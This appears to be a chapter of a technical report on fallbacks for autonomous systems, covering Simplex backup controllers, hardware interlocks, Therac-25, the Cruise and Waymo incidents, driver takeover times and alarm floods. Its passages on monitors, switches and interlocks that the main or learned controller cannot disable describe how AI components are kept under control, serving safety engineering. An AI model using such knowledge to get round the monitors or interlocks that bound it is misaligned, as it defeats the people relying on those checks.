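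When an alarm clears during a fallback, that is often poor evidence that normal operation is safe again, because the fallback itself may have cleared the alarm. For example, if a car's camera is loose and vibration at high speed blurs its images, slowing down will sharpen them. If the trigger isn't latched, the fallback will end when the alarm clears, letting the car speed up and blur the images again. It would be better to keep the fallback in place until someone has tightened the camera.

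When the cause is outside the system, as with fading light, the release condition can require the monitor to return "established", with a margin, for a sustained period. A car that stopped driving itself when the light fell to 1,000 lux might resume only after five minutes above 1,500 lux, so that a brief gap in the clouds is not enough. If the monitor returns "unknown", the fallback should stay in place.

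## Backup systems and hardware interlocks

When a machine moves too fast for a person to step in, the fallback has to be automatic. It can be a second controller that takes over from the main one, or an electrical device that cuts the power. The assurance case then depends on the fallback, so engineers have to show that it works and under which conditions.

### The Simplex architecture

Many backup controllers follow a design from the 1990s called the Simplex architecture. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe its parts as a main controller built for performance, a backup controller built for safety, and a decision module that combines the monitor with the switch. At every update:

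1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the state of the machine and works out whether it could leave the backup's safe set before the next update.
3. If it could not, the switch passes the main controller's command to the motors.
4. If it could, the switch gives control to the backup controller, which keeps the machine inside the safe set.

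Engineers have to prove that the backup keeps the machine safe from every state in the safe set, that the monitor and switch always act in time, and that the main controller cannot disable the other parts, for example by crashing a computer they share. They need to prove nothing else about the main controller. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the proof gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after updating that controller. That makes the design attractive for learned controllers. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, which they think a backup should supplement rather than replace.

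The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), it runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

A car is a harder case because perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. Simplex duplicates the controller but not the software that interprets the sensors. If that software misses a pedestrian, nothing triggers the monitor to switch to the backup, which would not brake either. The safety case therefore still has to show that the perception software is correct, even though there is no precise specification to check it against.

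Jackson and colleagues argue that giving the monitor its own, simpler perception system would not be enough. The monitor should be simple enough to verify, avoid needless interventions, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, but in a car a conventional monitor cannot do all three. For example, a monitor that brakes when 10% of its laser readings come from nearby objects will miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. A much lower threshold would make the car brake for snowflakes, and software that distinguishes snow from obstacles may be too complex to verify.

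In their alternative, the main system sends the monitor a certificate with each proposed action, containing laser readings that show a clear path. Each reading from a distant object shows that nothing blocks the line to it, and enough such lines rule out any obstacle above a certain size. The main system can leave out readings from the snowflakes but cannot forge readings, because the sensor signs them electronically. The monitor only has to check the certificate, which takes far less code than interpreting the scene. Jackson and colleagues built this for a model race car and formally verified the laser check. The safety case still depends on the sensors themselves, and the car still needs a fallback for when the main system cannot produce a valid certificate.

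### Checking the backup's plan at runtime

It can also be difficult to prove in advance that a backup controller is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note that there is no direct method of proving this for machines with nonlinear dynamics. Their design allows an unproven backup, even a neural network, and checks each plan the backup produces.

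At step i, the main controller proposes a command. The backup then writes a plan t that begins with this command and ends in a condition the machine can hold, such as standing still. The decision module already stores a safe plan s from the previous step. It simulates t and sets

s ← t if t is safe, otherwise s stays as it is

It then carries out the first command of s and keeps the rest for the next step. If the plan runs out, the module repeats its last command.

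The look-ahead trigger in the wall example simulates a fixed fallback, full braking. In Black-Box Simplex, the backup controller computes a new plan each time, and the system stores the last plan that passed the simulation. If either controller crashes or the simulation takes too long, the machine follows the stored plan.

The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces each plan only with another safe one, so the machine always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers produce. This theorem would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan, which would keep the machine from doing anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the main controller keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the backup always finds one, and the module always recognises it.

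In one test, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle at the same time. Two collided when the networks flew without the checks, but with them all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

The assurance case now depends on the decision module and its model of the machine. A guarantee derived from that model no longer holds if the real machine behaves too differently, so the case must assume that the model stays accurate enough during operation. A monitor can sometimes check this assumption. Ruchkin and colleagues, for example, tested whether an underwater vehicle was still turning as its model predicted.

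### Deriving the switch from each component's assumptions

Many machines have several controllers, each of which may need its own backup. Phan and colleagues give the example of a small rover with a planner that chooses destinations and a navigator that steers to them. The rover must never run out of power, so when the battery is low, the planner's backup sends it to the last power station it visited. This works only if the navigator can get the rover there on the remaining energy.

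In Component-Based Simplex, engineers write a contract for each component, stating its assumptions and guarantees. Each assumption has to match another component's guarantee. For example, if the planner guarantees enough power whenever the navigator stays within an energy limit, and the navigator guarantees that it always stays within that limit, then together they guarantee enough power.

The contracts also determine when to switch. The navigator guarantees that driving back to the station uses no more energy than the rover has used since leaving it. Suppose the rover has used 40 units and can use at most one more before the next check. If it carries on, it may use that unit and then need 41 more to return, so the planner must switch now unless the battery holds at least 42.

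Only the navigator's backup controller guarantees that limit, so when the planner switches to its backup, the navigator has to switch too, even though it has done nothing wrong. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. If each component switched independently, the navigator would stay on its main controller. A single central switch would have to handle every combination of main and backup controllers, of which there are 1,024 for ten components.

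The energy guarantee may not hold outside the model. A rover that rolled downhill to its present position would need more energy to climb back, so level ground would be another operating assumption.

| Design | What engineers prove beforehand | What the software checks in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Simplex | The backup is safe throughout its safe set | Whether the machine is about to leave that set |
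| Black-Box Simplex | The decision module accepts only safe plans | Whether each new plan is safe |
| Component-Based Simplex | The components' contracts together imply safety | Whether a component is about to break its contract |

### What ASTM F3269 asks

In aviation, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers such designs. It offers them as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft, though parts may also apply to crewed ones.

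The ASTM F3269 standard calls the main controller the complex function and the backup the recovery function. Between them are a safety monitor, a switch and an input manager, which checks data before the other parts use it. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explained the standard's main requirements while ASTM's members were still voting on the text.

The protective parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, for example, the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery function must all meet the strictest level, but the autopilot itself need not. Its developers can then use commercial software whose source code they have never seen, and can update it with little new certification work.

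At every point in the complex function's operating range, there must also be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's autopilot can fly at 25 metres per second but its recovery function works only up to 20, the developers must either improve the recovery function or limit the drone to 20. The operational design domain can therefore include only conditions in which the fallback works.

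However, the rule can miss gaps in coverage because developers choose the dimensions that describe the operating range, such as speed or sensor range. If they leave out icing, a recovery function that fails in ice will not show up as missing coverage. The standard also does not specify how to build each part. It allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but the person's reaction time then counts against the time budget.

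### Auto GCAS in service

F3269 includes ground collision avoidance as a worked example. The best-documented backup of this kind is the F-16's Auto GCAS, which backs up a human pilot.

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* gives the student pilot's account of the recovery on 5 May 2016. He lost consciousness without the usual narrowing of vision and woke to hear his instructor calling "recover", with the ground approaching fast. He pulled up at once, but Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright. According to the US Air Force's materiel command (AFMC), a pilot can end the automatic recovery at any time.

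The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved by the system since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm repeated those figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy also plans to install it on some jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

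These counts of successes leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. Testing supplies some of the missing information. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, which suggests a true failure rate below about 0.2% in conditions like those of the tests. The saves are still unusually strong evidence for this field, because they come from real emergencies. However, this backup has a simple task, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre is nearly always right.

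### Hardware interlocks

The backup controllers described so far all run on software. A hardware interlock is a physical or electrical device that blocks a dangerous action unless some condition is met, without relying on the AI system's software. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven prevents it from heating while the door is open. Other safeguards look similar but respond to different things.

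| Safeguard | What makes it act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | A physical condition, such as an open door | Anything its switch cannot sense |
| Software check | A program's test of a command or reading | Faults in that program, its data or its computer |
| Emergency stop | A person pressing a button | Danger that nobody has noticed |
| Watchdog timer | A missing "still running" signal from a program | A program that runs on time but gives wrong commands |

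A watchdog timer is the easiest safeguard to overrate for AI. It catches a neural network that has frozen, but it misses one that misreads every image with high confidence, because that network still sends its signals on time.

Engineers usually design interlocks on the energise-to-run principle, so the machine runs only while current flows through the safety circuit. A broken wire, a loose plug or a power cut then stops the machine, just as an open door does. This causes needless stops, but if a current triggered the stop instead, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody needed protection.

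Consider a factory robot inside a fence with one door, controlled by software that includes a vision model.

1. Opening the door forces apart two separate contacts in its switch.
2. A safety relay detects the break and cuts the current to two contactors, which are heavy electrical switches placed one after the other in the robot's power supply.
3. Both contactors spring open. Either one is enough to cut the power to the motors.
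4. The brakes on the robot's joints, which need current to stay off, clamp shut.
5. When the door closes, the robot stays still until somebody presses a reset button outside the fence, from where they can see that nobody is inside.

The relay also prevents the robot from restarting if either contactor failed to open. Without that check, a contactor with welded contacts could go unnoticed until the other one failed too.

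The AI software may read the state of the door, but it cannot close the contactors. If the vision model classifies the cell as empty while a technician is walking in, opening the door still cuts the power. Many factories use a programmable safety controller instead of the relay, and this is also independent of the AI system as long as the AI system cannot change the controller's program.

The interlock also has a time budget, because the robot must stop before a person coming through the door can reach it. Safety engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, a person can walk 0.8 metres in that time, so the robot's reach must end at least that far from the door. If there isn't room for that gap, a lock has to hold the door shut until the robot has stopped.

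### Integrity levels

How reliable an interlock must be depends on the risk it controls. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Each level applies to a safety function, such as "cut the power when the door opens", not to a whole machine.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
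|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Workers open the robot's door often, so the last column applies. Suppose one chain of switch, relay and contactor fails dangerously twice in a million hours. That rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, falls within level 1. With a second chain, and a test of both every time the door opens (about once an hour), the chance that both fail independently within the same hour is negligible. But if 4% of failures have a shared cause that disables both chains, the pair fails 0.04 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 8 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which falls within level 3.

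Meeting the failure rate is not enough to claim the level, because the standard also sets requirements for the design process to catch errors that have no failure rate, such as a wiring mistake in the drawings. This is one reason it is hard to claim a high level for a neural network. A failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one failure in more than a thousand years of continuous operation, and no test of a learned component could last that long. With an interlock, developers can claim the level for a door switch instead of the network.

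However, a door switch doesn't detect a technician who climbs the fence, and workers sometimes defeat an interlock by taping a spare key to the switch so they can work with the door open. The safety case assumes that nobody does this, so that assumption should be monitored too.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the standard example of what can happen when designers replace hardware interlocks with software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the main investigation in 1993.

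The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it used a much stronger electron beam and placed a metal target and a filter in its path. The strong beam was extremely dangerous without them. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the strong beam from firing unless the target and filter were in place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these circuits and interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the settings.

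In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. The software did not apply the correction to part of its setup, and the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place. A different fault caused a third accident, in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. The software skipped its check of the machine's position whenever a counter was at zero, and the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass.

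The Therac-20 also contained the first of these faults. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, students who typed unusual sequences kept blowing its fuses, but no patient received an overdose. This is close to a natural experiment on hardware interlocks, because the same software error killed patients only on the Therac-25, which lacked them.

In its 1983 safety analysis, the manufacturer excluded software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. The safety argument therefore depended on the software being correct, but the design no longer included the parts that would have protected patients if it was not. After the accidents, the manufacturer added hardware protection, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after one abnormal pulse.

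### A fallback has assumptions of its own

Fallbacks can also cause harm when they activate. On American Airlines flight 903 in 1997, the display computers reset themselves because they classified data from a fast roll as faulty. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) reports that the displays were lost for two to three seconds and quotes the first officer as saying that this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". According to the NTSB, the pilots still had standby indicators for attitude, airspeed and altitude, although Rushby writes that they lost all their instruments.

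The reset was sensibly meant to keep false readings from the crew, but it relied on the assumption that only faulty data could show a roll of more than 40 degrees a second. That assumption holds in normal flight but fails in an upset, when pilots most need the displays. Airbus told the NTSB that it knew of no earlier reset during an upset, so years of ordinary service had never tested the assumption. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets and, until then, a warning to crews.

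Rushby concludes that engineers should choose fallbacks for the aircraft as a whole rather than for each unit separately. Resetting is a reasonable fallback for a display considered alone, but it is dangerous when the aircraft is in an upset. In the Boeing 777 incident near Perth, the aircraft could have switched the autopilot to a different source of air data. Even an identical unit might have worked, because it might not have had the faulty accelerometers that caused the first one to fail.

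A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the same problem in a driverless car. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which was operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The vehicle was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the term road-vehicle standards use for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, where another car may hit the vehicle from behind. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the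 crash as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, even though one of the vehicle's cameras showed her legs throughout. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

The fallback therefore relied on the perception system that had just failed. It assumed that the software had correctly identified what the vehicle had hit and that the way to the kerb was clear. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. Staying put needs fewer assumptions than driving, because it doesn't depend on identifying what is around or underneath the vehicle. A stopped vehicle can block traffic or an ambulance, but if the system can't tell what is under the car after a collision, that is a strong reason not to move.

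### Systems that cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a car can, and cutting the power to its controls would cause the disaster that the fallback should prevent. Its backup must keep the aircraft flying, as the 777's secondary controller does, and remain available until it lands.

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone's safe plan could lead to the nearest emergency landing site, and that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross. Under the theorem, a plan is safe only if the aircraft could follow it forever, but real aircraft run out of fuel. Circling is therefore a temporary measure, which Mehmood and colleagues intend to give a person time to intervene. Auto GCAS has a similar limit. It prevents a crash and then returns control to the pilot, but it cannot land the aircraft if the pilot does not recover.

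Some industrial plants have the same difficulty. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full-power heat immediately after shutdown, so the fallback needs continued cooling as well as an interlock that stops the chain reaction. In many designs, this cooling requires pumps and a power supply. The safety case for such a system has to show how long each temporary condition can last and what follows it.

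### Fallbacks for learned controllers

Recent work extends these designs to AI systems that make higher-level decisions, where the main difficulty is deciding what the backup should protect. In Tsai and Hariri's driving simulations, a Simplex-style safety layer detected none of the faulty mission commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint, because it checked for collisions and a car can miss a checkpoint while driving safely. Cars with this layer completed no more missions than cars without it. Tsai and Hariri's own trigger also checks the mission, but the fallback it starts only keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. This protects the car but does not return it to a checkpoint it has missed.

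*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes stricter limits on large general-purpose models, which would help interpret scenes and suggest plans but would not control the machine directly. A learned controller would run under a Simplex layer with a verified backup, and each learned component would have to report "unknown" when one of its assumptions failed. The paper is a research agenda, so the design has not yet been tested.

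In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system that their company has built. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine checks them against fixed limits, and a trusted physics program or collision-avoidance algorithm makes the final decision. They argue that a learned model's confidence cannot replace this check, because the model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has not encountered before.

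Grosvenor and colleagues' strongest results come from engineering simulations and space operations. For example, their system raised the share of airflow simulations that ran to a valid solution from under 1% to 74% in 100 trials. This shows that learned agents can be useful under outside control, but it is weak evidence about fallbacks, because when the rules engine rejects a step in a simulation, the computer can wait or try again. An aircraft near the ground cannot. A reactor control system would also need a safe replacement for a rejected command at once, but the team lists parts of its reactor system as goals for research.

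## Alerting people and handing over control

Many automatic fallbacks only give a person more time to act. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after the recovery, and somebody still has to decide where a circling drone should land. Other systems skip the automatic step and alert a person as soon as a monitor detects a violation. Either way, the assurance case relies on that person, so it has to specify what is expected of them.

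### What "human fallback" can mean

A person may receive information about a violated assumption, authorise an action that the system proposes, or take control. A fleet manager who is told that a camera calibration is overdue only receives information. A remote assistant who confirms that a robotaxi may cross a junction authorises the action, but the car still does the driving. A driver takes control by taking the wheel when an automated car reaches its limits.

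| Role | Attention | Skill | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives information | Reads the message before it matters | Can tell whether it is serious | Can take the system out of service, or reach someone who can | Hours or days |
| Authorises an action | Is free when the request arrives | Can judge the scene from what the system sends | May refuse | As long as the system can safely wait |
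| Takes control | Is watching, or can look up at once | Can operate the machine in the conditions that defeated the software | Has controls that override the software | Seconds |

Every entry can become false while the system is in use, so each one is an operating assumption, like daylight or a clean lens. The fleet manager may be on holiday, the assistant may be busy with another car, and the driver may be asleep. A safety case can also confuse the roles. For example, the hazard analysis may rely on someone to stop a machine when the system is only designed to send that person a message, so nobody is assigned to stop it.

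Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers how their systems handled errors and violations during operation in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*. The most common answer was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing over control (20%) and autonomous action (16%). None of the listed answers was about asking a person for permission.

Only 34 people answered the question, and they could choose several responses. The percentages add up to about 100, so they are probably shares of all the answers, not of the developers. The data are from spring 2019, when only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning. Developers reported moderate or major difficulties with human-computer interaction for 9% of components. Their alerts may have worked well, or the developers may not have seen the problems operators had.

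### How long drivers take to respond

The most thorough measurements of people taking control come from research on automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In these studies, the car drove itself until a warning or a hazard appeared, and researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

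Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were one second faster the next time. Drivers were 1.35 seconds slower when they had more time available, which suggests that they chose some of the delay. Zhang and colleagues point out that people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel.

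A safety case cannot rely on the average takeover time, because slower drivers also have to take over safely. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) describes a study in which Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton observed 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. When nothing was urgent, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The slowest might have been quicker in an emergency, but a driver cannot always tell from a warning that there is one.

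Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Drivers also start to brake before they fully understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. Another study found that drivers were most aware of their surroundings when they had 16 to 30 seconds of warning.

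The time left before a collision can keep shrinking after a driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars whose assistance systems steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the time until the two vehicles would touch at their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its minimum, on average, about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

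The handovers may not have caused the danger. Drivers take over because a situation is getting worse, and it might have got worse still if the assistance system had stayed in control. But the hazard can continue after the handover, so a safety case should cover that period too. Wang and Zhou recommend continuing to assess the risk of a collision while the driver's braking takes effect.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and propose a simple formula for the warning a driver needs:

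time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and carry out a manoeuvre. In the studies that allowed the calculation, the recommended budgets left a buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, or about 8.7 seconds in all. Recommendations for particular situations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm, so a longer warning is not always better.

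Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which one car alerted its driver to take control an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone could respond in time, so in those situations the driver has to be watching the road already.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

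*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies what one type of automated car must do while it waits for the driver to take over. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. When such a system reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over, and must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill.

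The table shows how this works at 130 km/h if the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², which is normally the hardest braking the regulation allows in this manoeuvre.

| Time after the demand | Distance travelled | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The car requests a takeover |
| 2.7 s | 98 m | The average driver in Zhang and colleagues' data has responded |
| 4 s | 144 m | The latest moment for a stronger warning, including vibration |
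| 10 s | 361 m | The earliest moment for the car to start its stopping manoeuvre |
| 19 s | 524 m | The car is stationary |

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time and slightly more than the 8.7 seconds derived from Liang and colleagues' review, but the slowest driver in the Southampton study took 25.7 seconds. That driver's car would have stopped on the motorway, which is dangerous, but it would not have kept driving with no one in control.

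The driver does not always get the 10 seconds. Before a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unforeseen event, it must issue the demand on detection, however close the event is. The regulation never relies on the driver alone to protect against a sudden hazard. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, and after a severe failure it may start the stopping manoeuvre at once.

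It also requires the car to monitor the assumption that a driver is available. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also find at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot, it must warn the driver and, after at most 15 seconds of warning, issue the demand, so an "unknown" verdict on the driver leads to the same demand as a violation.

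This monitor is slow. If a driver loses consciousness just after the car has registered two signs of availability, the car may take 30 seconds to detect it, 15 more to issue the demand and at least another 10 to begin stopping. At 130 km/h, it would travel 2 km in those 55 seconds, a delay that is tolerable only because the car can still drive itself.

The monitor also does not cover everything in the table of roles. It can detect whether a driver is awake, but not whether they can control a car on ice. When the car issues a demand, it must switch off any film on its own screens. This rule does not cover a phone in the driver's hand, though handheld devices caused one of the largest delays that Zhang and colleagues measured.

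### Complacency and lost trust

A driver under Regulation 157 may look away until the car demands that they take over. Operators of many other systems have to watch continuously for rare failures, and they tend to become complacent and stop checking a system because it has always worked. In the 2018 Tempe crash, the test car's operator spent much of the final minutes looking at a mobile phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little about its operators' complacency.

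Too many false alarms cause the opposite problem, since people stop responding to alarms they no longer believe. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) includes both problems in an assurance argument. The system it covers uses machine learning to look for anomalies in data from a robotic arm used in human spaceflight, and alerts ground staff. The argument lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. One is that operators may grow complacent because they trust the software to watch for danger. Another is that a high rate of false alarms may make them insensitive to its reports.

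Engineers cannot remove both of these defeaters by adjusting the alarm threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms, but operators who get fewer alarms have less reason to stay alert.

Once the argument names these risks, somebody can monitor them. An operator's response times are easy to record, as is the share of alerts they dismiss within a second or two. Supervisors can also insert test alerts with known answers. If operators miss a growing number of these, the assumption about attention is failing, even if no accident has happened yet.

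### Alarm floods

Even an alert and well-trained operator can handle only so many alarms. In process plants such as refineries, a single fault can set off dozens, in what engineers call an alarm flood. If a pump fails, for example, the flow drops, a tank overfills and a reactor heats up, and each change triggers its own alarm.

On 24 July 1994 an explosion hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, about five hours after lightning had disturbed the plant. A valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The important alarms were lost among the many others that the two operators received. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that there had been 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds.

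Two documents set the usual benchmarks for alarm rates. Under EEMUA 191, a guide by a British association of plant operators, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. IEC 62682, the international standard on alarm management, gives similar figures per operator.

| Alarms for one operator | Usual judgement |
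|---|---|
| About 6 an hour | Acceptable |
| About 12 an hour | The most that is manageable over long periods |
| 10 or more in ten minutes | An alarm flood |

By this measure, each operator at Milford Haven received about 13 times as many alarms as the threshold for a flood. Monitors on AI systems can easily reach such rates. The camera system in the earlier example would produce 36 false alarms an hour, six times the acceptable number.

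Plants reduce the load mainly by restricting what counts as an alarm. Under IEC 62682, an alarm must require a timely response from the operator. Anything else belongs in a log or on a status display. Engineers can also suppress alarms that follow from another one, so that a pump failure produces one alarm instead of twelve. To do the same for assumption monitors, engineers should work out in advance which assumptions are likely to fail together.

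### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and the city's driverless taxis overloaded the people who help them. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and videos showed Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

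Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also request that a person confirm its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests rose sharply, creating a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

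The company does not give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays, but invented figures can show how such a backlog grows. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day they receive 10 a minute and nobody waits. In a power cut they receive 60 a minute, and the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes.

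The fallback was reasonable for each car alone. A car that was unsure at a dark junction asked a person, and stopping to wait for an answer was usually safe. But the safety of the whole fleet also depended on the assumption that few cars would ask at the same time. That assumption holds when requests have separate causes, such as a delivery van in one place and a broken light in another. The power cut caused the same problem at hundreds of junctions, so the cars all asked the same group of people for help, much as fog can disable two redundant sensors at once.

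Other people who might have helped were busy for the same reason. Police officers had to direct traffic by hand, and the city asked residents to stay at home to keep the streets clear for emergency services. Some of the stationary robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentator's post for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Freeing them might mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

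Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and reports that they worked during smaller power cuts. Those were a poor guide to a large one, because a queue barely forms until requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, and then it grows quickly. The company now plans to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This information would replace many separate requests, much as suppressing the alarms that follow from a pump failure leaves operators with fewer to handle. It would also remove some human checks, so safety at dark junctions would depend more on the cars' automated decisions.

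A fleet operator could monitor the staffing assumption directly, since it is easy to measure how many requests are waiting and what share of them have the same cause. A trigger could stop new trips when the expected wait passes one minute, well before hundreds of cars are stopped in the road.

### What an alert should contain

Someone who receives an alert needs to know which assumption has failed, what the system is doing about it, what choices remain and what will happen if they do nothing. A car whose pedestrian detector depends on daylight might display the message "Too dark to detect pedestrians reliably. Slowing to 30 km/h. Take over, or the car will park at the next lay-by." A message such as "perception degraded" would leave the driver to work all of this out.

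More detail in an alert is not always useful. There are only four possible responses to a jet engine fault, so if two possible faults both call for reduced power, the alert doesn't need to distinguish between them. Rushby therefore proposes that software should look for the diagnosis and the remedy together, and stop refining the diagnosis once the best action is clear. A mechanic who needs to know the exact fault can read it in the log after landing.

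A crew may need little diagnosis to respond to a fault. When an Airbus A340 ran short of fuel in 2005, it would have been enough to alert the pilots that fuel was no longer reaching the tanks that feed the engines, and that they could open the valves to share fuel or divert to a nearer airport. They did not need to know what was wrong with the fuel computers.

Rushby adds that people need to understand the reasons for a recommended action, and that the software should account for what they already know. The model used to search for a remedy can also represent the information available to the operator. Engineers have used similar models of pilots' beliefs to find situations in which a crew would misunderstand what the automation was doing. If a recommendation makes sense only to someone who knows that a backup has already taken over, it should include that fact.

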